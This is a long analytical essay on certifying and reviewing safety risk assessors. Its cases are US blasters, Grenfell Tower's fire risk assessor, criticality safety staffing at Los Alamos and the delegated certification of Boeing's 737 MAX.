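American surface coal mines require certificates from blasters, who are both workers and assessors because they plan the use of explosives and take charge of it. The company must submit a blast design to the regulator if blasting will take place within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of a home, school, church or public building outside the mine's permit area, or within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of an active or abandoned underground mine. A certified blaster must prepare and sign the design, and the regulator may require changes. The text of the rule is on FindLaw.

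The design is a risk assessment in the form of an engineering plan. It includes sketches of the drill-hole pattern, the delays between charges, and the decking, which is inert material that divides the explosive in a hole into separate charges. Delays and decking limit how much explosive goes off at once, and so how hard the ground shakes. The blaster also states the type and amount of explosive, gives the critical dimensions, and describes the buildings to protect. The blaster must also discuss how the design will keep ground vibration, the pressure wave in the air, and flying rock within legal limits.

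Under the eCFR's *Permanent Regulatory Program Requirements* (1983), candidates for certification must be trained and pass a written examination on the technical side of blasting and the law on explosives. The topics include geology, the layout and timing of holes, vibration, and hazards that are hard to predict, such as lightning, stray electric currents and misfires. The regulator must also check the candidate's practical experience, including whether their past conduct suits someone responsible for explosives.

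A certificate lasts for a fixed period. Federal law lets each state's regulator decide whether to require a new examination, more training or other proof of continued competence before renewing it. The regulator can suspend or revoke a certificate for breaking explosives law or lying to obtain it, and must do so if the conduct was wilful. Blasters may not delegate their responsibility to anyone without a certificate.

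In *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations; Permanent Regulatory Program* (1983), the federal Office of Surface Mining (OSM) rejected a proposal from some mining companies for separate blasting certificates for office and field staff. Companies had pointed out that the person who loads the holes is often not the person who designs them, but OSM held that the person responsible for a blast needs to know both loading and design. It did agree that the rest of the crew need no certificate if a certified blaster directs and trains them. Fewer people therefore have to pass the examination, and each blast still has one person who answers for it.

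OSM also dropped an earlier plan for a national examination and let states write their own, so that training could reflect local rock and methods. One critic objected that no state had yet set up an acceptable programme. Letting states write the examination also allows one that wants more mining to make it easier, and OSM's approval of each programme is the main check on that.

### An engineer's signature on a well

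After the Macondo blowout in 2010, the United States began requiring a registered professional engineer to certify the design of an offshore well's casing (the steel pipe that lines the well) and of the cement around it. The engineer must certify that the design suits its purpose under the conditions expected in the well, and the company submits this statement with its application to drill. This certification applies to a document, whereas the state board's registration applies to the engineer.

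The engineer's registration is much broader than a blaster's certificate, which is based on an examination in the task the blaster will do. A state board usually asks for a degree, several years of experience and written examinations, and then relies on engineers to refuse work outside their competence. Broad registration suits a field where designs vary widely, but it gives a regulator less assurance that the person who signed knows about cementing deep wells.

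The law also requires a blaster and at least one other person to be present when the charges go off, whereas an engineer can sign a well design without ever seeing the well. At Macondo the cement failed to seal the well, and the crew then misread a pressure test that should have warned them. A signature on the design might have led someone to question the cement earlier, but it would not have helped the crew read the test correctly.

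### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of 120 flats in west London, and killed 72 people. English law requires the person responsible for a building's shared areas to have a "suitable and sufficient" fire risk assessment. At Grenfell the responsible person was the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which managed housing for the borough of Kensington and Chelsea.

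The assessor was Carl Stokes, a former firefighter who first assessed the tower in 2009 for the consultancy Salvus. In 2010 the TMO gave him the work as a sole trader instead, and he kept it until the fire, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 38*. He had put letters after his name on a sample assessment he sent to the TMO. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 36* reported that he had either made them up or taken them from training courses he had attended.

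The inquiry concluded that he had misrepresented his experience and was "ill-qualified" to assess a building of that size and complexity, let alone all of the TMO's buildings. He missed critical hazards and often did not check whether the TMO had dealt with those he had reported. The London Fire Brigade raised concerns about his competence, but the TMO kept relying on him and had nobody to check the quality of his work.

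The front doors of the flats show how Stokes's assessments failed. Each was a fire door and was supposed to have a device that pulled it shut, to keep smoke from a burning flat out of the lobby. Assessors at the time generally thought it enough to inspect 10 per cent of the doors in a building, on both sides. Stokes said he tried to look at about 5 per cent. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought it unlikely that he routinely looked at the inside of any, where the closing device is.

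In four assessments between 2012 and 2016, Stokes reported defects in only four doors, and only one of these was a missing closer, on a door that happened to be open. Another assessor found at least three closers missing in June 2014, but Stokes found none missing that October. Stokes also reported none missing after an inspection in October 2016, and about a week later a fire brigade officer found three defective closers. After the fire, investigators found about 77 of the 120 closers missing or broken.

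Checking six doors at random, 5 per cent of the total, would have taken Stokes a few more minutes. If as many closers had been faulty when he visited, he would have had only about a 1 in 600 chance of finding all six in order.

It is less clear that a certificate would have changed this. A certifying body would probably have caught the false qualifications, but Stokes knew that closers mattered. He had added a question about them to the standard template, and in 2011 he had warned the TMO that residents might remove them. He could have answered an examination question on fire doors, but he did not do the checks, and a written test does not measure whether an assessor will. Others also contributed. The TMO's repair staff sometimes removed closers without replacing them, and a few months before the fire the borough council decided against a system of regular inspections.

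The cladding was even further outside what an ordinary certificate would cover. MHCLG says fire risk assessors are unlikely to be competent to assess external walls unless they also have fire engineering qualifications. According to Mills & Reeve's *Building Safety* (2026), the government has introduced a bill on unsafe cladding under which the owners of many blocks would not need a separate assessment of the walls if an ordinary fire risk assessment finds no sign of a problem there. An assessor who cannot recognise dangerous cladding could therefore end the inquiry before a specialist sees the building.

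### Recommendation 26

Doubts about fire risk assessors go back at least to 2009, when a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. The law firm DWF notes that the government at the time preferred to let the industry regulate itself. An official review in 2018 found that fire risk assessments were often little more than a "tick box" exercise by someone without demonstrable competence.

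In its final report in September 2024, the inquiry recommended that the government set up a compulsory system to certify the competence of everyone who offers services as a fire risk assessor (Recommendation 26). The government accepted the recommendation in full and promised to legislate so that a UKAS-accredited body would verify each assessor's competence.

MHCLG's consultation, which opened on 26 March 2026, asked whether building owners should still be allowed to write their own fire risk assessments. The ministry thought that if it reserved assessments of some buildings for registered professionals, those buildings should at least include residential blocks of 18 metres or seven storeys and above. It also proposed a public register, a code of conduct, and several levels of certificate to match the complexity of the building. Assessors would have to keep up their training and renew their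 certificates.

The consultation closed on 18 June. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists Recommendation 26 as "in progress" and gives October to December 2026 for the government's response. A new law will have to wait for parliamentary time. UKAS is already running a pilot for bodies that want to certify assessors. The law does not yet require certification, although UKAS's *Help shape the future of Fire Risk Assessor accreditation* describes it as "now mandatory".

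### Who checks the checker

A reviewer checking a sample of Stokes's work would probably have found the missing door closers, so there is a case for putting effort into reviewers before assessors. Each reviewer can cover many assessors, so a country needs fewer reviewers than assessors.

Certifying reviewers does not make them independent, however. After licensed asbestos removal in Britain, an accredited analyst must inspect the cleaned area, rather than a document, before people may return. HSE found that removal contractors hired the analyst on just over half of these jobs, and respondents to its consultation described commercial pressure on analysts to pass areas quickly. Accreditation had not prevented this pressure, so HSE addressed it with a separate rule. From 25 November 2027, removal contractors may no longer choose the analyst.

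Certification schemes must also decide who is fit to judge candidates. When OSM set up blaster certification, a mining company suggested that the state officials who ran it should hold certificates too. OSM left that to the states. MHCLG has asked whether the staff who judge fire risk assessors' applications should hold a certificate at the same level or higher. If every examiner needed a certificate, each layer of examiners would need another to examine it. Schemes usually stop at accreditation, which works only if the accrediting body checks how well candidates perform after they pass, as well as the paperwork.

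### The argument for certifying assessors

Anyone who wants compulsory certificates for assessors has to show that an examiner can test the skill, that people who pass write better assessments, and that the improvement is worth the money and the loss of the assessors who will leave. None of these is obvious, and the evidence is weaker for each than for the one before it.

Blasting comes closest to being a testable skill. Much of a blast design is calculation, and instruments can show afterwards whether the vibration stayed within the limit, so examiners know what a good answer looks like. Fire risk assessment has fewer right answers. The hardest part is noticing what is missing, but exam questions tend to name the hazard.

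An examiner can partly overcome this by sending candidates into a real building with known faults and counting how many they find. This costs more than a written exam and covers only the faults the examiner knows about. It would not help with a problem like the vibration at San Onofre, which the engineers did not foresee. For unfamiliar technology, a certificate can show that a person has mastered the established methods, but it provides little evidence of whether those methods are enough.

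Whether certified assessors write better assessments is largely unknown. The Home Office's *Fire risk assessors in England* (2024) surveyed 1,272 assessors in 2023. Of those with a certificate, 58 per cent rated their own competence as "advanced", compared with 17 per cent of those who belonged to no scheme or professional body. Certified assessors also had more annual refresher training and assessed more tall buildings. But the respondents chose to take part and rated themselves, and Stokes would presumably have rated himself highly too. A better study would give the same buildings to certified and uncertified assessors and compare the faults they report.

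Even if certified assessors are better, certification may not be the reason. While certification is voluntary, it attracts people who take the work seriously. A compulsory scheme would require everyone else to seek it too, so the average certificate holder would be weaker than today's, though the worst assessors would be excluded. Supporters can fairly reply that excluding them is the purpose, and that the case of Stokes was about the least competent assessors.

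Certification has an advantage that does not depend on the examination. A blaster who signs a dangerous design can lose the certificate and with it the right to do the job for anyone in that state. This gives the blaster a strong reason to refuse, and a justification they can give a manager who is impatient to proceed. An employee without a certificate has less to lose by signing. The company may look for another blaster who will sign, but that person runs the same risk. The effect depends on regulators withdrawing certificates, and on someone reviewing the designs closely enough to know when they should.

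A certificate can also make other people careless. The TMO relied on Stokes uncritically when he had only letters after his name, and an official certificate would have given it more reason to do so. The 2010 crane rule would have encouraged the same mistake by ending the employer's duty to check competence. The remedy is to keep that duty alongside the certificate, as OSHA did in 2018.

The remaining objection is about the supply of assessors. About 3 million buildings in England need a fire risk assessment. Assessing each one every three years would take 10,000 assessors, each covering 100 buildings a year. Nobody knows how many assessors there are. In the Home Office survey, more than half covered fewer than 50 buildings a year, 65 per cent were 50 or older, and only 46 per cent belonged to a certification or registration scheme. Cost was the most common reason for not joining one. Some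 older assessors would probably retire rather than sit an examination.

How much supply a country can afford to lose depends on how much better the remaining assessors are. Suppose that uncertified assessors find 70 per cent of serious faults and certified ones find 90 per cent, and that 1,000 buildings each have one serious fault. Before certification, assessors find 700 faults. If certification cuts the number of buildings they can cover by 20 per cent, they find:

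800 × 0.9 = 720

That is slightly better. With a cut of 25 per cent, they find 675, and the country is worse off than before. The break-even point is a cut of 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 22 per cent. If the uncertified assessors were already finding 80 per cent of the faults, a cut of only 11 per cent would cancel the gain. The real percentages are unknown, which is a good reason to measure them before making certificates compulsory everywhere.

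The government can improve these odds by choosing how to introduce certification. One of MHCLG's options is to start with the most dangerous buildings, so that certified assessors go to places where a missed fault could kill many people before they go to simple premises. Another is to start with the most skilled assessors. A third is to require certificates from everyone on the same day, which is easier to understand but needs longer preparation. MHCLG also suggests apprenticeships and a way for experienced assessors to prove their competence without starting again.

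Starting with the dangerous buildings seems the best of these, because it limits the shortage and would show whether certified assessors find more. It works less well where every operation is dangerous, so that there are no simple cases that can wait, and experts are scarce from the start, as with the criticality safety engineers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

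## Los Alamos, where every operation needed an assessment and few could write one

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico makes plutonium cores, or "pits", for American nuclear warheads and takes old ones apart to see how they are ageing. In 2013 no other American site did either job. The work takes place in a concrete building called PF-4, mostly in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets that workers reach into through attached gloves. The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, and a contractor runs it under the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In 2013 that contractor was Los Alamos National Security (LANS), a consortium that included Bechtel and the University of California.

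The department required a written criticality safety evaluation for every operation with fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Los Alamos had 513 such operations and hardly anyone qualified to write the evaluations.

### How plutonium goes critical

When a plutonium atom absorbs a neutron, it can split and release two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, and the rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. Engineers track this with a number called k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 5 after 50 generations. If k is 1.1, they grow to about 117,000. If k is 1, the reaction sustains itself and the material is "critical".

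An accidental criticality releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it is not a nuclear explosion. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) reported nearly two dozen deaths from such accidents in half a century.

Mass, shape, water and spacing affect k most. A larger mass raises k because neutrons have more atoms to hit before they reach the surface. A ball is more dangerous than a thin sheet of the same mass because it has less surface for neutrons to escape through. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split plutonium atoms, and bounces escaping neutrons back. Spacing matters because neutrons that escape from one piece can enter the next.

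Criticality can surprise even people who handle nuclear material every day. Don Nichols, a former NNSA safety chief, told the Center for Public Integrity about an operator who noticed that a liquid in a stirring machine was becoming critical and switched off the stirrer, which made things worse. Elsewhere, analysts had judged an operation safe, but more workers than expected stood around it, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into the material.

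At PF-4 in August 2011, technicians laid eight plutonium rods side by side on a table to photograph them. Malone (2017) writes in *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* that a few more rods nearby would have caused a disaster. Nobody had planned or authorised this, and the technicians broke the posted limits.

### Writing an evaluation

Suppose workers weigh plutonium metal in a glove box, one container at a time, and a cooling-water pipe runs past the container. The analyst, who is the assessor here, first describes the operation, including the form of the metal, the largest mass, the size of the container and whatever else is in the box.

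The next step is to list the credible abnormal conditions. A worker might bring in a second container, several people might crowd round, or the pipe might leak and flood the container.

The analyst then calculates k for each condition with a computer model. A result just under 1 is not good enough, because the model may be wrong. If comparisons with experiments show that it could be out by 0.02, and the analyst keeps a further safety margin of 0.02, the highest acceptable result is:

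1 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.96

The values of k in this table are invented to show the method.

| Condition | k with the first mass limit | k with the mass cut by a third |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, one dry container | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Several people crowd round | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Second container alongside | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pipe leaks and floods the container | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The leak scenario fails the test at the first mass limit. The laboratory could move the pipe or use a watertight container, but in this example the analyst reduces the mass instead. American standards also recommend that a criticality be possible only if at least two unlikely, independent things go wrong together, so the analyst would check combinations such as a leak while a second container is in the box.

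Finally, the analyst turns the result into limits that workers can follow without knowing what k is. Here the limits are one container at a time, a maximum weight, and no liquids or plastic packaging, since plastic slows neutrons much as water does. They go into the written procedure and onto a sign at the glove box. One evaluation covers every batch within these assessed limits.

The calculation is the part a computer can do. The evaluation still fails if the analyst never noticed the pipe.

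### Who may write one

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, publishes the standard for training these engineers, ANSI/ANS-8.26, and revised it in 2024. Its *Two updated standards on criticality safety published* (2025) lists the main elements. Engineers have to understand how mass, shape and similar factors affect the chain reaction, predict how close a process is to critical, study past accidents and get practical experience with fissile systems. Managers can choose from the competences in the standard to build a programme for their own site. The standard is not meant to lead to professional certification.

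The employer therefore decides who is competent, so this is qualification rather than certification. Employers also set the requirements for reviewers. In 2014 someone asked whether both the author and the reviewer of an evaluation had to be qualified for the particular facility. The American Nuclear Society replied in *ANS Answers Inquiry on ANSI/ANS-8.19-2005, "Administrative Practices for Nuclear Criticality Safety"* (2014) that the author was meant to be a qualified engineer, but that the standards then in force did not specify a reviewer's qualifications, so each site had to define them. It added that a reviewer less qualified than the author would not meet the intention.

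Knowledge of the particular plant matters a great deal, as the pipe shows, so a qualification earned at one site does not automatically count at another. A qualified engineer at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, who volunteered to move to the Nevada test site had to qualify again there. A site that loses its engineers therefore can't put replacements to work immediately. Experts told the Center for Public Integrity that a newcomer needs about 18 months to qualify and up to five years to become proficient.

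### 135 operations without an evaluation

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 as an independent federal body to advise the Energy Secretary on safety. Its staff visited Los Alamos in May 2013, and its chairman, Winokur (2013), sent their findings to the Secretary that July. Of the laboratory's 513 operations with fissile material, 135 had no criticality safety evaluation, and 110 of those were in PF-4. The laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors. It had calculated that it needed 17 analysts, not counting the work of clearing the backlog. A panel of federal experts expected hiring, training and qualifying enough people to take three to five years.

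Managers had known about the missing evaluations for eight years. Until 2005 Los Alamos relied more on its experts' knowledge than on documents. That year the NNSA found that this did not meet the department's rules, and in 2006 LANS began a plan to write an evaluation for every operation. Written checks showed that the experts' judgements had not always been right. In 2007, after questions from the board's staff, LANS discovered that the amount of plutonium it allowed in some PF-4 storage rooms could have gone critical.

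As a stopgap, LANS and the NNSA's local office then agreed that analysts would review the existing limits to make sure they were cautious, and that work would continue while they caught up on the evaluations. The board's staff found little documentation of that review. Progress on the evaluations stalled when analysts began to leave, in 2011 by one official account and in 2012 by another.

If the part-timers worked half-time, the four analysts could do the work of three. At one month of an analyst's time per evaluation, they would need 45 months to write the 135 missing evaluations, even if they did nothing else. Seventeen analysts would need about eight months. But the same few analysts also had to answer workers' questions, investigate broken limits, review one another's work and correct existing evaluations.

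The rule required an evaluation for each operation, but in practice work could go on without one, and LANS continued a quarter of its operations that way rather than stop them. British offshore law is stricter, since a platform cannot start operating until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

### Evaluations that missed the accident

The board's staff also read the updated evaluations for 12 operations at PF-4. Four did not cover the effects of a fire or an earthquake. One of those four left out a nearby cooling-water system that could leak and surround a container with water. Another evaluation assumed without explanation that nobody would ever put more than three containers together. Another relied on the absence of materials that slow neutrons but set no rule against them, although workers commonly used polyethylene packaging in that storage area.

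The safety margins were also thin. Los Alamos accepted any k up to 0.98, which left 0.02 for everything that might be wrong. Its own comparisons with experiments showed that the model's error could use up 0.0099 to 0.0186 of that, leaving 0.0014 to 0.0101. Livermore typically kept a margin of 0.02 on top of the model's error. By that standard, the limit at Los Alamos should have been between about 0.96 and 0.97, and eight of the 12 evaluations included an abnormal condition above 0.96. These results were for accidents, not normal work, so they do not mean the operations were about to go critical. But analysts had called conditions safe that another laboratory might have sent back for more controls.

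The operating procedures omitted most of the controls. Workers relied on the signs at their workstations, which needed no formal approval and were sometimes unclear or inconsistent. Container labels usually gave a tracking number and the type of material but not the mass, so a worker could not check a mass limit from the label. About 70 per cent of the procedures for fissile material in PF-4 were "reference" documents that did not have to be at the workstation.

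During the visit, the board's staff found a container in part of a glove box where the limits allowed no fissile material. LANS correctly cleared the room and called the criticality staff. At the meeting the next day, several workers and production managers argued that the limit had not applied because the box held no liquid at the time. They may have been right about the physics that day, but a limit that workers can reinterpret on the spot no longer protects them from conditions they haven't thought of.

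### The pause

In mid-2013 four federal safety experts told Neile Miller, the acting head of the NNSA, that Los Alamos did not have enough people who knew how to prevent a criticality. She phoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended closing the plutonium operations immediately. McMillan thought the laboratory could fix the problems while work continued, but he changed his mind during the call. On 27 June he paused the work in PF-4 and told staff that a pause of less than a year would not significantly affect what the laboratory had to deliver.

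The laboratory's own rules had long stated that if written procedures, disciplined operations or criticality controls were inadequate, the only safe course was to stop until they were fixed. By that standard the pause came years late. It took a phone call from Washington, prompted by experts who were not on the production schedule and did not depend on the contractor for their jobs. Still, the pause is the strongest evidence that the requirement had some force, because it stopped valuable work for lack of qualified people and sound documents before an accident forced a stop.

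LANS restarted the operations in stages, beginning with those least likely to cause a criticality. It rewrote the procedures and checked the limits for each one, and cut the permitted mass of plutonium. Senior supervisors watched the work. The lower mass limits made up for evaluations that were still deficient, because an operation with much less plutonium stays subcritical even if the analyst has missed something.

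By August 2014, storage, waste shipping and several kinds of measurement had resumed (NNSA, 2014). LANS still had to assess its readiness to resume casting, machining and assembly. Chemical processing of plutonium in liquids, where criticality is hardest to control, needed both a LANS assessment and a federal one. In May, Winokur had warned that McMillan was trying to restart high-risk work without first setting written safety standards for it.

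The Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility* (2016) found that the restarted operations were safe and that workers knew and followed the posted limits. But LANS had moved people away from maintaining the improvements to restart more operations. It had also misread the NNSA's approval of its improvement plan as permission to keep running on deficient evaluations.

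### What the pause cost

Los Alamos estimated internally in 2013 that an idle PF-4 cost more than $1 million a day in lost productivity, or over $365 million a year. Multiplying that by the length of the pause would overstate the total, since some work resumed early. The laboratory also missed 29 planned tests of pits from existing warheads. When it finally tried one in 2016, a set-up mistake destroyed the pit without producing a result. The laboratory abandoned another test because nobody had finished the safety analysis.

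Los Alamos also made no new pits for the arsenal during those years, but it had already stopped making them in 2011, so the pause explains only part of that gap. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government adviser, called the missed tests "extremely embarrassing" but thought the existing pits would still work.

In March 2017 the head of the NNSA announced that PF-4 had safely resumed all its plutonium work. The Center for Public Integrity disputed this, because the laboratory did not yet have permission to process plutonium in liquids. One such process, which recycles plutonium with nitric acid, resumed only in the year to September 2025, according to the NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). During its readiness reviews, the NNSA found that staff had planned the waste processing around standards that were 12 years old. People retire and rules change during a long stoppage,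 which makes restarting harder.

According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture 'Needs Improvement,' According To NNSA*, the NNSA removed LANS from the contract eight years before the last contract period it could have earned, after the closure of PF-4 and a separate accident with nuclear waste. Triad National Security took over in 2018. The incentives had been less clear in 2016, when the companies behind LANS still earned $10.7 million of the $14.4 million profit available for the category of work that included making and testing pits.

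Nobody knows whether the pause prevented a death. PF-4 had no criticality accident before or after it, but a single accident might have closed the building for longer. Hiring analysts in 2006, when LANS decided to write the evaluations, would have been cheaper. Even at $400,000 a year each, a generous guess, 13 extra analysts would have cost about $5 million a year, less than the cost of leaving the building idle for a week.

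### Rebuilding the supply

Once the operations had stopped, the laboratory hired analysts quickly, but the number it thought it needed kept rising.

| Date | Analysts | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 4 qualified, 2 of them part-time | 17 |
| September 2013 | 8 qualified, 11 in training | 23 |
| February 2017 | 10 qualified | 27 |
| Early 2021 | 27 | 27 |
| September 2024 | 24 qualified, 15 in training | 9 posts vacant |

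The September 2013 figures come from Jacobson's *DOE Report Outlines Criticality Safety Shortfalls* (2014), and the 2021 figures come from ExchangeMonitor's *LANL Criticality Safety Personnel at Critical Mass for Planned Pit Production* (2021). The counts may treat subcontractors differently. Even so, the laboratory took more than seven years to reach its target, while the federal panel had expected in 2013 that it would take three to five.

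The laboratory then had to keep the analysts it had trained. Triad planned for 10 per cent of them to leave each year, but about 16 per cent did. With 27 analysts, the laboratory must replace about four a year. Since each replacement takes 18 months to qualify, it needs six or seven trainees at all times to keep the number of analysts steady. If newcomers also take the full five years to become proficient, and people leave at the same rate whatever their experience, nearly half of the qualified analysts will not yet be proficient.

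According to the Department of Energy's *2024 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the 17 qualified analysts employed by the laboratory had an average of seven years' experience, while the seven qualified subcontractors averaged 29 years. Much of the deepest knowledge therefore belongs to people who may soon retire.

The department still rated the programme "Good", and fewer than a dozen evaluations from the old backlog had yet to be put into use. Staff recorded 66 breaches of criticality rules in the year to September 2024, none of them in the three most serious of five categories. That is more than the 38 in 2013, but workers now report problems more readily, and the two counts may not use the same categories. Many of the breaches still involved too much material in one place or containers too close together.

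Analysts and production staff at the laboratory also developed one set of controls that can apply at many workstations in PF-4, so that each new evaluation needs less analysis. Similar operations can share most of an assessment, provided that somebody checks each workstation for hazards of its own, such as a leaking pipe.

The rule does not always lead to a shortage on this scale. In 2024 Livermore had 11 qualified analysts and no vacancies, and Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, had seven, with no breaches all year. Sandia, however, needs only one or two new evaluations a year. The requirement is easy to meet where operations are few and stable, but much harder at a plant with hundreds of operations that is trying to increase production, as Los Alamos is now.

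### Too few people to check

The people who review the analysts' work are also in short supply. In September 2024 the NNSA's local office had one qualified criticality specialist, with a year and a half of experience, overseeing Los Alamos day to day. DNFSB (2026) later reported that its resident inspectors had raised concerns about staffing in that office, which is choosing its activities based on risk, requirements and available staff.

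The board has also shrunk, and since October 2025 it has had only one of its five members, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). In a July letter to Congress, the board described the worst problems with access to information in its history (DNFSB, 2026). The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. It had also failed to deliver the annual criticality report due on 31 January 2026, so the board's latest staffing figures from that series are for September 2024.

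The Department of Energy (2026) points out that it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in the year to September 2025. All eight refusals came after that period.

In August 2025 the NNSA set up a team to speed up pit production, and its tasks include re-evaluating criticality analyses and controls. The board asked for the team's draft plan by 24 October but had not received it as of July 2026. Without it, the board cannot tell whether the plan would extend the shared controls that already save analysts' time or reduce safety margins to let more plutonium through the building.

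## When the operating company assesses itself

At Los Alamos, the contractor wrote the criticality evaluations for its own operations, and the government was responsible for checking them. Nearly every regime works this way. Oil companies write the safety cases for their platforms, drone companies score the risk of their own flights, and nuclear plants answer the eight screening questions about their own changes.

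Operating companies assess themselves mainly because they know their equipment better than a regulator usually can. They have the drawings, the maintenance records and the people who run the equipment every day. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, reports roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, and 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing.

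The company also writes its own assessment so that it remains responsible for the result. If the regulator wrote it, the company could blame the regulator for any missed hazard. British offshore law rules out that excuse for safety cases, as it does for well notifications. The regulator, HSE, tells its inspectors in *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* that accepting a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors decide whether the document makes a reasoned case, but they do not verify its facts. The company keeps its duty even if a contractor runs the platform from day to day.

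The drawback of this arrangement is that the assessor works for the people who will have to pay for whatever the assessor finds. A serious fault can mean a redesign, a delay or a cancelled contract, and that pressure can affect even an honest assessor. People who have worked on a system for years share assumptions about it, as the Nimrod's engineers did, and they know which answer their managers hope for. The regulator mostly learns what the company chooses to write down.

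### Five kinds of check

Regimes deal with this by adding a reviewer, who can stand at different distances from the author.

The least independent check on a risk assessment is the author's own review. It takes almost no effort and catches slips, such as a wrong unit or a missing page. It rarely catches a wrong assumption, because the author still believes it.

A reviewer inside the company who did not write the assessment can look at it afresh, knows the equipment and can see confidential data. The company has to spare a second skilled person, which was hard at Los Alamos, where the same few analysts wrote the evaluations and reviewed one another's. The reviewer also has the same employer as the author, but British law accepts an internal well examiner who passes its test of independence. For offshore structures, HSE does not let one person both examine an item and repair it. If one company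 does both jobs, it needs strong arrangements to keep the examination objective.

An outside reviewer paid by the company has seen how other companies' systems fail and does not depend on the assessment author's boss for a promotion. The company must pay a fee, wait while the reviewer learns the system, and share its secrets. It also chooses the reviewer, so it can pick a more agreeable one next time. The same problem applies to evaluators paid by AI developers.

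If the state approves the reviewers, a reviewing firm that passes poor work can lose its approval. If the state also assigns each company a reviewer, the company can no longer shop around for one. The state then needs people who can judge reviewers, and a short list of approved firms can create a queue.

The regulator's own staff are the most independent of the company, and they can refuse permission. But there are fewer of them than of other assessors, and they know the system least. Once they have approved something, they also have a motive to believe it is safe.

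Distance between author and reviewer matters because a reviewer who thinks like the author will tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that an author misses 10 of every 100 serious faults, and a reviewer finds 80 per cent of what the author missed. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2 faults remain. But if 5 of the 10 come from an assumption they share, the reviewer finds none of those and 4 of the other 5, so 6 remain. A second reviewer with the same assumption would reduce the 6 only to about 5, while an outsider without it, who also finds 80 per cent, would reduce them to about 1.

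### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

A regulator's approval can turn into a check by the company's own staff. The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the work. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer runs a unit whose members make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing employs the members of its unit, though legally they represent the FAA. Boeing's other engineers supply the data, the unit decides whether the data show compliance, and the FAA supervises and audits the unit.

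Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer as its representatives, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under the newer programme, the representatives reported to managers at Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing wanted it to handle like earlier 737s, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

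In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when sensors showed both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing also removed the acceleration requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Two activations in a row could move the stabiliser 5 degrees, about as far as it could go, and one faulty sensor was enough to trigger both.

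The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still described the 0.6-degree version. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

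The new version of MCAS was outside the limits assessed in the old analysis. One of the nuclear screening questions is whether equipment could malfunction with a new result. An engineer who compared the two versions would have had to answer yes, but Boeing would still have been doing the assessment itself.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds. It did not tell the FAA that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and had thought the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

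The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times after take-off from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on the previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. That flight's captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

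Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, thought this made things worse, because a system that passes such an aircraft must itself be faulty. The committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "regulatory capture" at the FAA, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated.

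Delegation was one of several causes. Even with all the facts, FAA engineers might have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots, and some FAA staff failed to pass on what they knew. But delegation made it easy for a dangerous change to reach passengers without any specialist outside Boeing examining the final version as a whole.

### Delegation since the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit, and managers who interfere with the unit's work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

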